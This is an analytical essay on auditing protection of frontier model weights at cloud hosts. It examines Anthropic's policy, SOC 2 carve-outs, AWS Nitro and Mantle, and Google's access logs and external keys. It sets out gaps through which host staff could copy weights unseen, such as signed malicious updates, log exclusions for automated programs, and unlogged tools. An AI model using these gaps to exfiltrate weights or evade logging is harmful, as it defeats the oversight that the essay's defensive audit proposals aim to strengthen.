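Karnofsky's own interpretation doesn't resolve Habryka's argument, because very few people at a host would have authorised access to the weights. A technician or an executive without it would not count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would still have promised to protect the weights from an espionage team made up of such people. Karnofsky replied that people who can log in to the same machines without that authorisation would probably find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't confident of this. Only the broadest meaning of "sophisticated insider"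 removes the problem by definition. Under the other two, whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on how well the hosts protect their machines and buildings.

### The policy after the rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, no longer contains the list of attackers, the definition of insiders or the clause on partners' environments. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving on its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", and to reporting changes. The policy refers to hosts most directly where it requires the executive responsible for it to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

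Anthropic removed the sentence containing the disputed definition from the policy without ever settling the definition. The policy now contains less that a critic could catch Anthropic breaking or that an auditor could test.

Anthropic does address rival companies in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It recommends that companies have security roughly at RAND's SL4 once AI can automate AI research. The level of security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic would not recommend security against Google, even though Google would still have the servers, the staff and a commercial motive to take the weights.

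Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its measures against them. The February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections and has an appendix on weight security. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in less than a page, within an appendix on monitoring and restricting the company's own use of its models. Anthropic may redact the public version to honour contracts with third parties, so that version could omit terms agreed with a host.

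The August report disclosed a failure involving suppliers' staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among its most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Running a model through a stolen key is much less serious than copying it, and a labelling firm isn't a cloud host, so the incident is weak evidence about Amazon's or Google's controls. It does show that people Anthropic hadn't hired could use its models improperly for weeks before it found out.

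External review has expanded since the dispute. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. Reviewers read a nearly unredacted report and publish their view of its evidence and reasoning. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but neither review requires anyone to inspect the cloud providers that host its models.

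METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what reviewers do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's willingness to disagree with the company is encouraging, but the review was about what the models can do.

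Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR employees broader access, similar to that of its own risk team, except to user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. They could presumably read what Anthropic knows about its hosts, but this access would not show them anything the hosts have kept from Anthropic.

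### Which audit could settle the facts

An audit of Anthropic could establish where the weights are, at least until Anthropic hands them to a host. The auditor would compare Anthropic's list of deployments with its contracts, its cloud bills and the log of its key service, and ask about any region that appeared in one but not another. Copies that a host made for itself, such as backups of a managed service, would appear in none of these, so the auditor would need the host's records to find them.

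Whether an executive could order access to the weights depends on the host. An auditor would want to know who can open a rack, who can edit the entry records, and whether anyone is senior enough to waive the rules. A SOC 2 examination covers entry to data centres, but the auditor looks at how the controls worked during an ordinary year. A sample of properly approved entries gives little evidence of what staff would do if their own superiors told them to make an exception. Accountants call such an order management override, and it is a particular problem here because the host's management also signs the assertion that the auditor examines.

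One commenter maintained that Amazon's staff have no way into its servers, and Habryka replied that unlimited access to hardware defeats most defences. An experiment should test his claim that a competent team could extract the weights. The host could give outside specialists a server identical to those that run Claude, with worthless numbers in place of the real weights, and let them try to extract the numbers. If they succeeded, they would prove Habryka right about that type of machine. Failure would show only that this team could not do it in the time allowed, but that would still be better evidence than either side had in the comments.

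Anthropic's 2025 standard called for independent checks of the threat analysis, a sample-based audit of controls, and broad testing by well-regarded attack specialists. In the May report, Anthropic describes outside experts who probe its own infrastructure and product. Penetration testing of a hosting partner's hardware is listed among the partner's duties, so Anthropic would have to rely on the partner's results or negotiate the right to run its own tests.

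Anthropic would have to decide which people its promise covers before any of this could show whether it had kept that promise. An auditor needs criteria, and "protected against corporate espionage teams" can't be one while Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it includes employees of the companies hosting its weights.

### Leaving the host out of the audit

Anthropic says it has its own SOC 2 Type 2 report and several other certifications. But an auditor who examined Anthropic's controls over its weights usually won't have examined the places where Anthropic keeps them.

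Accountants call a supplier such as a cloud host a subservice organisation, and they can handle one in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the developer names the host in its system description, says what the host does, and lists the controls it expects the host to operate, known as complementary subservice organisation controls. The auditor does not test these controls, but does test how the developer supervises the host, often by checking that someone at the developer obtained and read the host's SOC 2 report. In the opinion, the auditor states that the developer meets the criteria only if the host's assumed controls also work.

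Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the host's relevant controls as part of the developer's examination. The host must describe its part of the system, sign its own assertion and give the auditor access. A large cloud provider has little reason to do this for every customer when it can commission one SOC 2 report and give it to them all, so developers that rent from one normally carve out its controls. Anthropic might be valuable enough to its hosts to negotiate an inclusive examination limited to the machines that hold its weights. Customers with access to Anthropic's full report can see which method the auditor used.

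An inclusive report would close the gap between the two audits without making either stricter. The auditor would still check only a sample and depend largely on records the host produced.

The host's auditor, in turn, assumes that customers operate certain controls of their own. The host's report lists these as complementary user entity controls, but the auditor does not test whether any particular customer operates them.

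| | Developer's SOC 2 report with the host carved out | Host's SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the auditor tests | The developer's, including its supervision of the host | The host's |
| Controls the auditor assumes | The host limits its staff's access to the machines | The customer sets permissions correctly and reviews activity in its account |
| Who must compare the two reports | The developer | Each customer, for itself |

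### Two clean reports and an unread log

Suppose a developer rents servers for its weights, and the host's support engineers can open a diagnostic session on a server when the developer reports a fault. The host records every session and sends the record to the developer's account. Someone has to compare the sessions with the developer's fault reports, because an engineer could have used a session with no matching report to copy the weights.

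The host states in its SOC 2 report that customers are responsible for reviewing activity in their accounts. Its auditor confirms that managers approved the engineers' access to the diagnostic tool and that the tool writes to the log, but has no reason to check whether any customer reads the log.

In its own report, the developer writes that it expects the host to restrict and monitor access to customers' machines by the host's own staff. The developer's auditor excludes that control under the carve-out, but confirms that the developer's security team obtained the host's report, read it and found no exceptions.

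A careful auditor would also ask which of the developer's controls corresponds to each duty the host assigns to customers. For example, the developer might point to its monthly review of account activity and show the auditor twelve signed copies. But if the developer designed that review to catch misuse by its own employees, the reviewers might filter the log by employee name and never see sessions opened by the host's engineers.

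In a hypothetical year, engineers open 40 sessions but the developer reports only 39 faults. Both auditors issue clean opinions, and both may have followed their standards. The extra session is in a log that the host delivered to the developer, but nobody looked at it. Someone who knew it was their job to check could find the session in an afternoon.

A developer can find gaps in the protection of its weights by listing each protective measure, naming one company as responsible for it, and checking which auditor tested it. A gap exists if the developer and the cloud provider each assign a measure to the other, or if the only evidence for a measure is a sentence in the other company's report.

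### Are model weights "customer content"?

This comparison is harder when the host runs the model as a managed service. The audit then depends on the provider's promise about customer content, which AWS defines in terms of what a customer transfers in connection with its own account.

Weights in storage that a developer rents easily fit that definition, but the weights of a model that the developer supplies for the provider to sell may not. In the second case, the developer acts more like a supplier than a customer. If the provider copies the weights into its own accounts, they are not stored in connection with the developer's account. The service's customers are the businesses that send requests to the model, and their content is those requests and the model's responses.

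The provider could then truthfully claim that its staff have no access to customer content, and pass a thorough audit of that claim, while the engineers who maintain the service read the weights as part of their work. The audit would give businesses that use the model useful evidence about the secrecy of their prompts, but it would give the developer no information about its weights.

A provider's audit might still cover the weights. If the developer delivers the model through an ordinary account with the provider, the weights might count as customer content, at least until the provider copies them elsewhere. SOC 2 examinations can also cover confidentiality. For that category, the accountants' criteria define confidential information by the custodian's obligation to limit access to it, which may come from a contract with someone other than a customer. A supply contract that requires the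 provider to keep the weights secret could therefore bring them within the audit. But AWS excludes Bedrock's foundation models without explanation, so it is unsafe to assume that its audit covers the weights.

The wording of the supply contract and of the provider's full SOC 2 report would probably decide the matter for any given model, but outsiders seldom see either. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by asking the provider to name the weights in its assertion. The provider could assert, for example, that its staff cannot read or copy models supplied by other companies in any account, including the provider's own. The auditor would then have to test controls over the weights, regardless of who counts as the customer.

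## Amazon's claim that its operators have no means of access

AWS makes an unusually strong claim about EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), where a developer can rent servers to run its own model. AWS writes that no person or system has a way to log in to the underlying machines, read the memory of a customer's server, or read customers' data on encrypted disks. In 2023 the British security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design behind the claim and found no gaps in it, but didn't check whether AWS had built what it described.

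### Replacing the login with a list of commands

A cloud provider normally uses a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical machine into several virtual servers, which AWS calls instances. In conventional systems, administrators fix faults by logging in to a privileged management system that runs on the same machine and controls its hardware. Liguori, an AWS vice president and engineer, points out in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. With that access, an administrator can read the memory of any instance on the machine, including model weights.

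In 2017 AWS introduced the Nitro System, which underlies all its modern instances. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts.

The *Nitro Cards* are small separate computers inside the server's case, with their own chips and firmware (built-in software). They handle storage, networking and management instead of the main board, where customers' programs run. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the AWS systems that manage it. The Controller verifies its own software in stages as it starts. If it finds a change, it can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.

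The *Nitro Security Chip* extends the Controller's supervision to the main board. It screens attempts to change the board's firmware and keeps the main processors from starting until the Controller has checked the software they will load.

The *Nitro Hypervisor* divides memory and processors among instances and assigns them accelerators. AWS left out most of what an intruder would look for, including a command line, a general file system and networking software. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for instructions from the Controller and never initiates contact with other components. An attempt to do so should set off an alarm.

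Operators maintain these servers through administrative APIs, which are fixed sets of commands that one program can send to another. The Controller checks that each request comes from someone with permission to make it, and logs the request. AWS states that none of the commands gives an operator access to customer data. If AWS is right, an operator has no command for copying model weights from a Nitro server. This differs from an ordinary server, where an administrator can log in and run a program that copies them, and a rule or an alert may be the only obstacle.

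Some rare faults are too subtle to diagnose without logging in, and AWS says it then has to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. This inconvenience makes the claim that operators have no access somewhat more credible, since a company with a secret way in would have little reason to accept it. However, outsiders have only AWS's own statements as evidence that its engineers work this way.

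Software updates are the more worrying route. AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while instances keep running, and customers barely notice. The new software must carry AWS's digital signature. But the hypervisor controls access to every instance's memory, so a malicious version with a valid signature might be able to copy the weights. AWS's claim therefore depends on who can get software signed and deployed, as well as on operators having no way to log in.

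### Seven claims

AWS hired NCC in the last quarter of 2022, after publicly promising customers more transparency about how it handles their data. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, calls the work an architecture review of the Nitro design. During a project that lasted several months, NCC's consultants spent several weeks on discussions and analysis to assess seven claims that AWS makes about its production servers. Redford and Kuan (2023) also issued the ten-page report in French as *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*.

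| What AWS claims | Why NCC accepted it |
|---|---|
| 1. No employee can log in to the machine underneath customers' instances | The design has no command line or similar tool, no way to add one and no emergency exception |
| 2. No administrative API can reach customers' content on that machine | No command reads content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection |
| 3. No employee can reach content on the machine's own disks or on encrypted EBS volumes, which are disks attached over the network | The machine's own disks are always encrypted, and the APIs can't create conditions in which anyone could read them |
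| 4. No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network | The encryption methods are suitable, and employees can neither obtain the keys nor switch the encryption off |
| 5. Every use of an administrative API requires proof of identity and permission | Operators need a digital pass that expires quickly and works only for certain machines and commands |
| 6. AWS logs every use of an administrative API | The log also records refused requests, and AWS monitors it continuously for suspicious patterns |
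| 7. The machines run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly | The checks begin at manufacture, and the procedures would stop even a malicious operator or Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions |

Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven. They found that operators can interact with the machines only through the APIs, and that no other AWS employees can use the APIs.

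NCC also considered how much harm a malicious operator could do with the permitted commands. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period, and NCC compared the worst outcome to a small hardware failure. An operator might, for example, be able to interrupt a model that is answering customers. That is a minor problem for a developer worried about theft, because an interruption doesn't give the operator a copy of the weights.

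The claims as worded don't rule out every way an operator could gain access. The third claim covers the machine's own disks and encrypted EBS volumes but doesn't mention AWS's other storage services, and NCC notes that customers can still choose unencrypted EBS volumes. None of the claims covers the key service, which could give an operator a way to reach stored weights without going through EC2 servers. The fourth claim covers only data that is already encrypted, and AWS says its cards automatically encrypt traffic between two instances only if both servers have compatible versions of the cards.

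None of the seven mentions accelerators either, where a model's weights are decrypted while it runs. AWS now claims that operators have no way to access data that customers send to an accelerator. In April 2024, Rama (2024) reported that AWS planned to extend Nitro's encryption to accelerators, including NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and the second generation of its own Trainium chip. AWS mentioned NCC's review in the same announcement, but NCC had finished it a year earlier. Some of NCC's findings probably carry over, since an operator who can't log in to a server can't reach its accelerators that way, but the new encryption would need its own review.

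### What NCC relied on and what it left out

Almost all the evidence came from AWS. NCC interviewed several senior engineers on the Nitro team, including the lead engineer, about the system's origins, purpose and operation. AWS also shared screens and supplied documents, some of them public, such as its white paper on Nitro security. The internal documents included a full description of the design with its threat models, the first design document, and papers on the digital passes and on how AWS deploys Nitro software. NCC read these on an AWS system and kept no copies.

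The paper on deployment contained redactions. They may be trivial, but the paper is the document most relevant to the seventh claim, which must hold for the other six to stay true after an update.

Redford and Kuan list four exclusions from their assessment:

- the services that control EC2 in general;
- the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro firmware and the software on the Nitro Cards;
- the Nitro Cards themselves;
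- the physical environment and physical security controls.

NCC's reviewers did no hands-on testing or technical validation, and they didn't review in detail how AWS had implemented particular components. They relied on what AWS's staff told them and on the design documents as AWS presented them. They write that NCC can't vouch for the accuracy of that information or of the conclusions drawn from it, or for whether the built system matches the design. All their statements about how Nitro works refer to its design.

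The assessment also covers only one point in time, so NCC gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced on AWS. NCC considered the server's secure startup process in its analysis but did not assess whether that process could withstand an attacker with physical access. It treated that question as out of scope or as a matter for another study.

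To evaluate the claim that nobody can log in to the machine, NCC asked only whether the design contained a login. It didn't, so NCC fully endorsed the claim without assessing the hypervisor that runs on the machine. NCC would have reached the same conclusion if a developer had mistakenly left a test login in the hypervisor's code.

The finding on the seventh claim also depends heavily on the word "unauthorised". NCC concluded that a malicious operator or developer couldn't add unauthorised functions. But if senior managers approved a function that reads customers' memory, AWS could test, sign and deploy it without any check in the design failing. This is close to the situation Habryka described, in which an executive at the host wants a developer's weights. Deploying such a function would probably need the cooperation of many people and would leave records. Still, the Nitro design protects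 much better against one dishonest operator than against AWS acting as a company.

NCC answers this partly by appealing to incentives. It argues that AWS employees have no reason to have access to customers' data, that such access would run against the company's business aims, and that everyone authorised to change the software has an incentive to prevent abuse. This is persuasive for a hospital's patient records, which would be of little use to Amazon, but less so for the weights of a leading AI model, because Amazon develops competing models. The incentive against theft is still strong, since discovery would do Amazon enormous damage, but a reviewer can't confirm incentives by reading a design.

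The monitoring also needs closer examination than a design review can provide. The team that develops the Nitro software also creates and runs the log of API requests. NCC reports that several layers of control restrict access to the logs, and that AWS's internal red team regularly tests the monitoring and finds that it works, but NCC didn't run such a test itself.

### How Amazon reported the result

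When AWS announced the review, Liguori wrote that "NCC has now issued its report and affirmed our claims." He quoted NCC's main finding, including its opening words, "As a matter of design", listed the seven claims, and linked to the report, which he said covered the scope and method. He didn't mention that NCC had excluded the hypervisor and the cards, that it had tested nothing, or that it couldn't say whether the built system matched the design.

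Liguori also wrote that the report "validates" the seven statements about AWS's production hosts. NCC didn't examine a production host, which is a physical machine with a particular version of the software on it, although Liguori's sentence, read literally, implies that someone did.

AWS has been inconsistent since then. On its digital sovereignty page, AWS writes that NCC independently validated the "security design" of the Nitro System, which is fair. In a conference talk three years after the review, AWS vice president Matt Wilson said that NCC had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims" (Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). On a product page, AWS goes further, describing a security model that "prohibits all administrative access" and eliminates "the possibility of human error and tampering". Nitro does allow administrative access through the APIs, and NCC never concluded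 that human error was impossible.

AWS has also written the restrictions on operators into its Service Terms, the contract with its customers. If AWS broke these terms, a customer might be able to take legal action, but would first have to find out that an operator had gained access.

### A design review compared with a SOC 2 examination

Suppose a provider's engineers can diagnose crashes with a command that copies a server's memory, and a manager must approve each use. A SOC 2 auditor checks 25 of the year's uses and finds that all were approved. The control works, and the auditor may have no reason to object to the command, since the SOC 2 criteria let the company choose its controls. An expert who reviews the design would see that staff can read customers' memory, even if nobody had used the command that year.

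This is an advantage for model weights because a reviewer who shows that improper copying is impossible doesn't need to rely on a sample, which would probably miss a single improper copy.

Suppose a sound design requires a second engineer to approve every software release, but the team sends out one release without that approval. A design review would miss this, while a SOC 2 auditor who compares the year's releases with their approvals might find it. Auditors also test controls on entry to data centres, which NCC excluded from its assessment. They repeat their examinations, whereas NCC assessed Nitro once and AWS has changed its software since.

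A SOC 2 audit can miss access if the list of access grants is incomplete, and a design review has the same weakness if the list of commands is incomplete. NCC checked for this by looking for other systems that existed or that the design would need. An expert can do this rather well, because every server needs some way to receive updates, report faults and recover from a crash. The reviewer can ask how AWS does each of these without a login and notice if an answer is missing. This should catch a tool that the engineers forgot to mention, but it is much less likely to catch one they agreed to conceal, since they also wrote the documents.

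A design review can also be small. NCC Group spent ten person-days on one for Google in 2024, examining whether the design of an encrypted disk service enforced two properties that protect the encryption key. To find out whether Nitro's hypervisor contains a hidden login, an auditor would have to read its source code, choose production servers at random, and confirm that the software on them was built from that code. Neither NCC's review nor a sample of approval tickets includes these checks.

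### AWS's own proof

No newer independent review of Nitro appears to be public. In his talk, Wilson listed four items under the heading of independent validation, but only NCC's review came from outside the company. The others were two AWS white papers and the Service Terms.

AWS has, however, done some work on the implementation, which NCC left out. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to instances' memory, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified in every possible case, not only the cases someone tests. Wilson puts the computer-checked proof at 330,000 lines.

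Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS proved that no unauthorised party can read or change an instance's private data. So far, the proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down an instance. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, work correctly. At its release, the Nitro Isolation Engine was available on instances that use AWS's Graviton5 processor, so a developer would need to check whether the servers that hold its weights have one.

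The mathematical proof is stronger evidence about the code than anything in NCC's review, but AWS produced it. A proof depends less on its author's honesty than an interview does, because anyone with the code and the proof can recheck it. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect both. An inspector would still have to judge whether the proof used the right specification. If the specification counted an AWS diagnostic service as an authorised party, for example, that service could read the weights even if the proof were correct. The inspector would also have to confirm that the servers run the version of the code that AWS proved correct.

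### Mantle and the models on Bedrock

The Nitro restrictions protect EC2's customers from the people who run EC2. A developer that rents EC2 instances can still let its own engineers log in to them. When a model runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's managed service, the instances belong to Bedrock, so AWS is in effect its own customer. A Bedrock engineer with a login to one of those instances might be able to read the weights even if nobody could log in to the underlying machine, and NCC's findings wouldn't rule this out.

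AWS's older safeguards on Bedrock were ordinary access controls. As AWS described them in December 2025, each operator could access only the systems needed for a task and only for as long as necessary, and AWS logged and monitored any access to systems with customer data. These controls imply that some operators had access.

In the same post, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the company introduced something stricter. Mantle is Bedrock's new inference engine, the software that runs a model to answer customers' requests. Its design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data", which AWS calls zero operator access. AWS makes several specific claims for it:

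- Operators can't sign in to the computers underneath. AWS has not installed the usual interactive tools, such as Secure Shell, Session Manager and serial consoles, anywhere in Mantle.
- Automated systems and restricted APIs take the place of manual administration.
- AWS must sign and verify every software update before it can be deployed.
- The services that handle model weights and process prompts are backed by attestation, a signed report from a security chip about the software that a machine has loaded.

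AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* now states that all Bedrock models benefit from zero operator access because both addresses to which customers send requests run on Mantle. These models include recent versions of Claude and GPT, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*.

AWS's explicit promise covers customer data, such as prompts and completions (the model's answers). AWS mentions weights only when it describes which services have attestation, and it doesn't say that operators have no means of reading or copying them. It may well intend this, because preventing anyone from signing in to a machine protects the weights in its memory along with the prompts. In his talk, Wilson said that models must run "without exposing inputs or model weights to operators", but he listed this requirement among the challenges of AI, and a developer would be unwise to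 treat it as a commitment about Mantle.

Weights and prompts also take different routes through the service. According to AWS, a prompt travels encrypted from the customer to Mantle. The developer has to supply the weights before any customer sends a prompt, and AWS has to store them and copy them to new machines as demand grows. A zero-access design for the inference engine doesn't necessarily cover the storage it loads the model from or the staff who receive the files. AWS doesn't discuss these steps in its post.

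The rule about signed software has the same limit here as for Nitro, because AWS decides what to sign. For its managed Kubernetes service, which coordinates programs across many servers, AWS specifies that several people must review and approve any change to the restricted administrative APIs. In the Mantle post, AWS doesn't say how many people must approve an update to the software that loads the weights. If one person could approve an update alone, that person would have a way to reach the weights.

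No independent review of Mantle appears to be public, so the public evidence for the claim that operators can't reach anything inside it is AWS's own account. NCC's review of Nitro examined a different layer of the system and was finished more than two and a half years before AWS announced Mantle. AWS's SOC reports cover Bedrock, but the 2024 edition excluded the foundation models from the controls it described.

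The model's developer isn't in a good position to check either. AWS says model providers can't see customers' prompts because the model runs in a Bedrock account that they can't enter. The same restriction keeps a company like Anthropic from looking inside the account where AWS runs its weights, so the company would have to negotiate for an audit or for evidence produced by the machines themselves.

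## Google's access logs and customer-held keys

AWS says its operators cannot access customers' data on its modern servers. Google acknowledges that its staff sometimes need to see customers' content. Its Access Transparency service gives customers a log of staff access, and Access Approval asks for their permission beforehand. Customers can also keep their encryption keys outside Google. A developer that uses these services can learn that someone opened its files without waiting for an auditor's report, but it still relies on Google to write the log.

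### What an entry contains

Most cloud logs record what the customer's own people do. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes a separate log for the actions of Google's personnel, which customers have to switch on. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, an entry includes:

- the file or other resource, and the type of action, such as a read;
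- the time;
- a code for the reason, with a detail such as a support case number;
- the person's job family, employer, office country and the country they connected from;
- the type of permission they had;
- a reference to the customer's approval, if Access Approval is on.

If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent made the access and the entry gives no location.

No field in a log entry gives the person's name or the amount of data they read. For model weights, the missing amount matters more than the missing name. An entry marked DATA_READ means the person had permission to read customer data, but Google Cloud warns that it is "not confirmation that Customer Data was accessed". A developer therefore can't tell from the entry whether an engineer looked at a file's settings or copied a terabyte of weights.

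Google uses five codes for the reason:

| Code | When Google uses it |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer asked for support |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google is debugging or repairing something, or its account managers are offering support unasked |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google is investigating a suspected outage or recovering from one |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is checking for security problems, fraud, abuse or breaches of its rules |
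| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is responding to a legal request |

A developer can check the first code against its own support cases, but it usually has nothing to check the others against, because the alert or investigation took place inside Google.

Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* promises log entries in "near real-time" but doesn't specify the delay. If the delay is short, a developer with an automatic alert might be able to interrupt a theft, as long as someone is available to respond, because copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes.

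### Which AI services it covers

Google's access log suits a developer that rents machines, because Google Cloud lists no exceptions to its coverage of Cloud Storage, rented servers and their disks, or Cloud TPU, which provides Google's own AI accelerators.

Google's logs are less complete for its managed AI platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), where staff access "isn't always logged". Google Cloud's documentation under the older name lists generative AI, training and inference as supported services, but excludes custom containers (software that the customer packages itself) when they serve models that the customer trained. This exception would apply to a developer that brought its own model and serving software to the platform. Staff who read the weights file in a storage bucket should still generate a log entry, but staff who accessed the program running the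 model might not.

The difficulty over "customer content" also arises when a developer supplies a model for Google to sell. Google Cloud (2025) defines customer data as data that customers or end users provide "through the services under their account". If Google keeps the weights in its own account, the developer may never receive a log of who opened them.

### When Google writes no entry

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five cases in which staff or systems can touch a customer's content without an entry:

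- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave a Google employee permission through its own account settings. The ordinary audit log records this access, if the customer has enabled it.
- The access isn't aimed at customer data, as when staff query the average size of records in a database that many customers share.
- Staff see only public identifiers or names, such as the name of a storage bucket.
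- Google's standard automated systems make the access.

An empty log can't prove that nobody at Google read the weights. The law may have required Google to read them and keep that secret, and the log excludes such cases.

The exclusion for automated systems leaves a larger gap in the log. The exclusion is sensible because programs constantly read stored files to check for corruption, and logging every such read would make human access hard to find. Google also says the log covers people who use automated systems to get at content, but that access can be hard to distinguish from routine activity. If an engineer modified a backup program to send the weights elsewhere, the reads might look like routine backups.

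Google exempts a program from logging only if it is built from source code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. Another system checks production software before deployment and alerts the team responsible if it falls short. Google Cloud claims only that this "reduces the potential" for one person to reach data through a program. The completeness of the log therefore depends on how strictly Google reviews software changes, and AWS's claims about Nitro likewise depended on strict review.

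### One support visit

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a Cloud Storage bucket and opens a support case after its servers report that one of the files is corrupt. Frontline support staff can see only less sensitive details, such as the bucket's name. The log excludes names, so this first look leaves no entry.

An engineer who needs the file itself has to use a trusted device, sign in with a physical security key, and go through a tool that checks the support case and the engineer's role. The tool may also require a colleague's approval. If the developer has turned on Access Approval, its administrator then gets an email or an automated message and can accept or refuse the request. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the service signs each request with a cryptographic key so that any later change to the request can be detected. The developer can supply this key.

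When the engineer reads the file, a log entry appears. If it resembled Google's sample, it would name the file and record an internal read for customer-initiated support, with the case number. It would also show that a Google LLC engineer whose office is in the United States connected from Canada, and it would include a reference to the developer's approval. The developer can revoke that approval at any time, and Google Cloud ends the access when the support case closes.

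The developer can check the case number and the approval against its own records, which nobody did in the earlier example of an unread log. But ending the engineer's access doesn't delete a copy the engineer has already made.

An unanswered request counts as refused, and it lapses after 14 days without activity. However, Google can approve a request automatically to deal with an urgent outage, and it then logs the request as "auto approved". According to one version of Google's overview, automatic approval is disabled for workloads under certain European packages, but another version omits this, so a European developer should ask for confirmation.

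Access Approval also has drawbacks. Google Cloud warns that support may become dramatically slower, that its service guarantees don't cover the resulting disruption, and that customers who need high availability shouldn't enable it. Because a public AI service needs high availability, its developer could keep the stored weights in a separate project and enable Access Approval only there. The servers that run the model would then not be covered.

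### An unaltered log can be incomplete

A log can be misleading because someone changed or deleted an entry, or because an access was never recorded. Protecting existing entries from tampering does not ensure that every access is recorded.

A system can make later changes detectable by storing a hash with each entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 500 then changes its hash and every hash after it, so a customer who kept one of the later hashes can detect the change. A simpler method, which Google supports, is for the developer to copy each entry to its own security system as it arrives. If Google's version of entry 500 later changed, it would no longer match the developer's copy.

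Suppose an engineer opened the weights between entries 500 and 501, using a tool that doesn't write to the log. The next recorded access would still become entry 501, the hashes would be consistent, and the developer's copy would match Google's, so none of these checks would reveal the unlogged access. Similarly, an auditor who samples from an incomplete list of access grants can't select the grants missing from it.

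A developer can run a limited test for missing log entries by storing a file of worthless numbers, reporting a fault that an engineer can diagnose only by opening the file, and checking whether an entry appears. This would test the ordinary support route, which Google probably logs most carefully, but not emergency tools or an altered program.

An auditor inside Google could go much further:

1. List every internal tool and program that can read stored files, and look for omissions by checking which identities the storage system accepts.
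2. Use each tool on a test account, including the emergency ones, and look for the resulting entries.
3. Take the storage system's own record of reads for a few randomly chosen days, and ask Google to match each read to a customer's request, an approved automated program or a log entry.

Any read still unaccounted for would need an explanation. The auditor would also have to examine how Google distinguishes access by programs from access by people, because a wrong label could make a theft look like maintenance. Even then, the audit would miss any read that left no trace in either system.

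### What the SOC 2 scope adds

Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page lists Access Transparency, Access Approval, External Key Manager and Key Access Justifications as services in scope. Google names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors. It issues its main report quarterly, twice as often as AWS, and each edition covers twelve months. The edition for the year to 31 July 2026 was due in late September, according to its published schedule.

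The list doesn't show which tests the auditors ran. For Access Transparency, they could have checked only that engineers review changes to its code and that few people can administer it. Neither check would detect a support tool that opens customer files without creating a log entry. A developer with access to the full report should look for a test in which someone opened a customer's file and the auditor then checked for the log entry.

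### A key that Google doesn't hold

Google normally keeps the encryption keys for its customers' stored data. With External Key Manager, the customer keeps a key in its own system or another company's. Google Cloud says it never receives or caches this key and must contact the outside system for each operation that uses it. The service works with Cloud Storage, the disks of rented servers and the managed AI platform.

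In simplified form, a server loads encrypted weights as follows:

1. The storage service holds the weights encrypted under a data key. That data key is itself encrypted in two layers, one with a key inside Google and the other with the outside key.
2. When a server requests the weights, Google sends the encrypted data key to the outside key manager.
3. The key manager checks whether Google has permission, removes its layer and returns the result.
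4. Google removes the other layer, decrypts the weights and delivers them to the server.

If the customer has enabled logging in its key manager, step 3 leaves a record that Google's staff can't edit or suppress. This improves on Access Transparency because an operator decrypting the stored weights would have to use the outside key manager, even if no Google tool logged the access. The operator could avoid this only by finding a copy that the outside key doesn't protect, or a data key that Google has already unlocked and kept.

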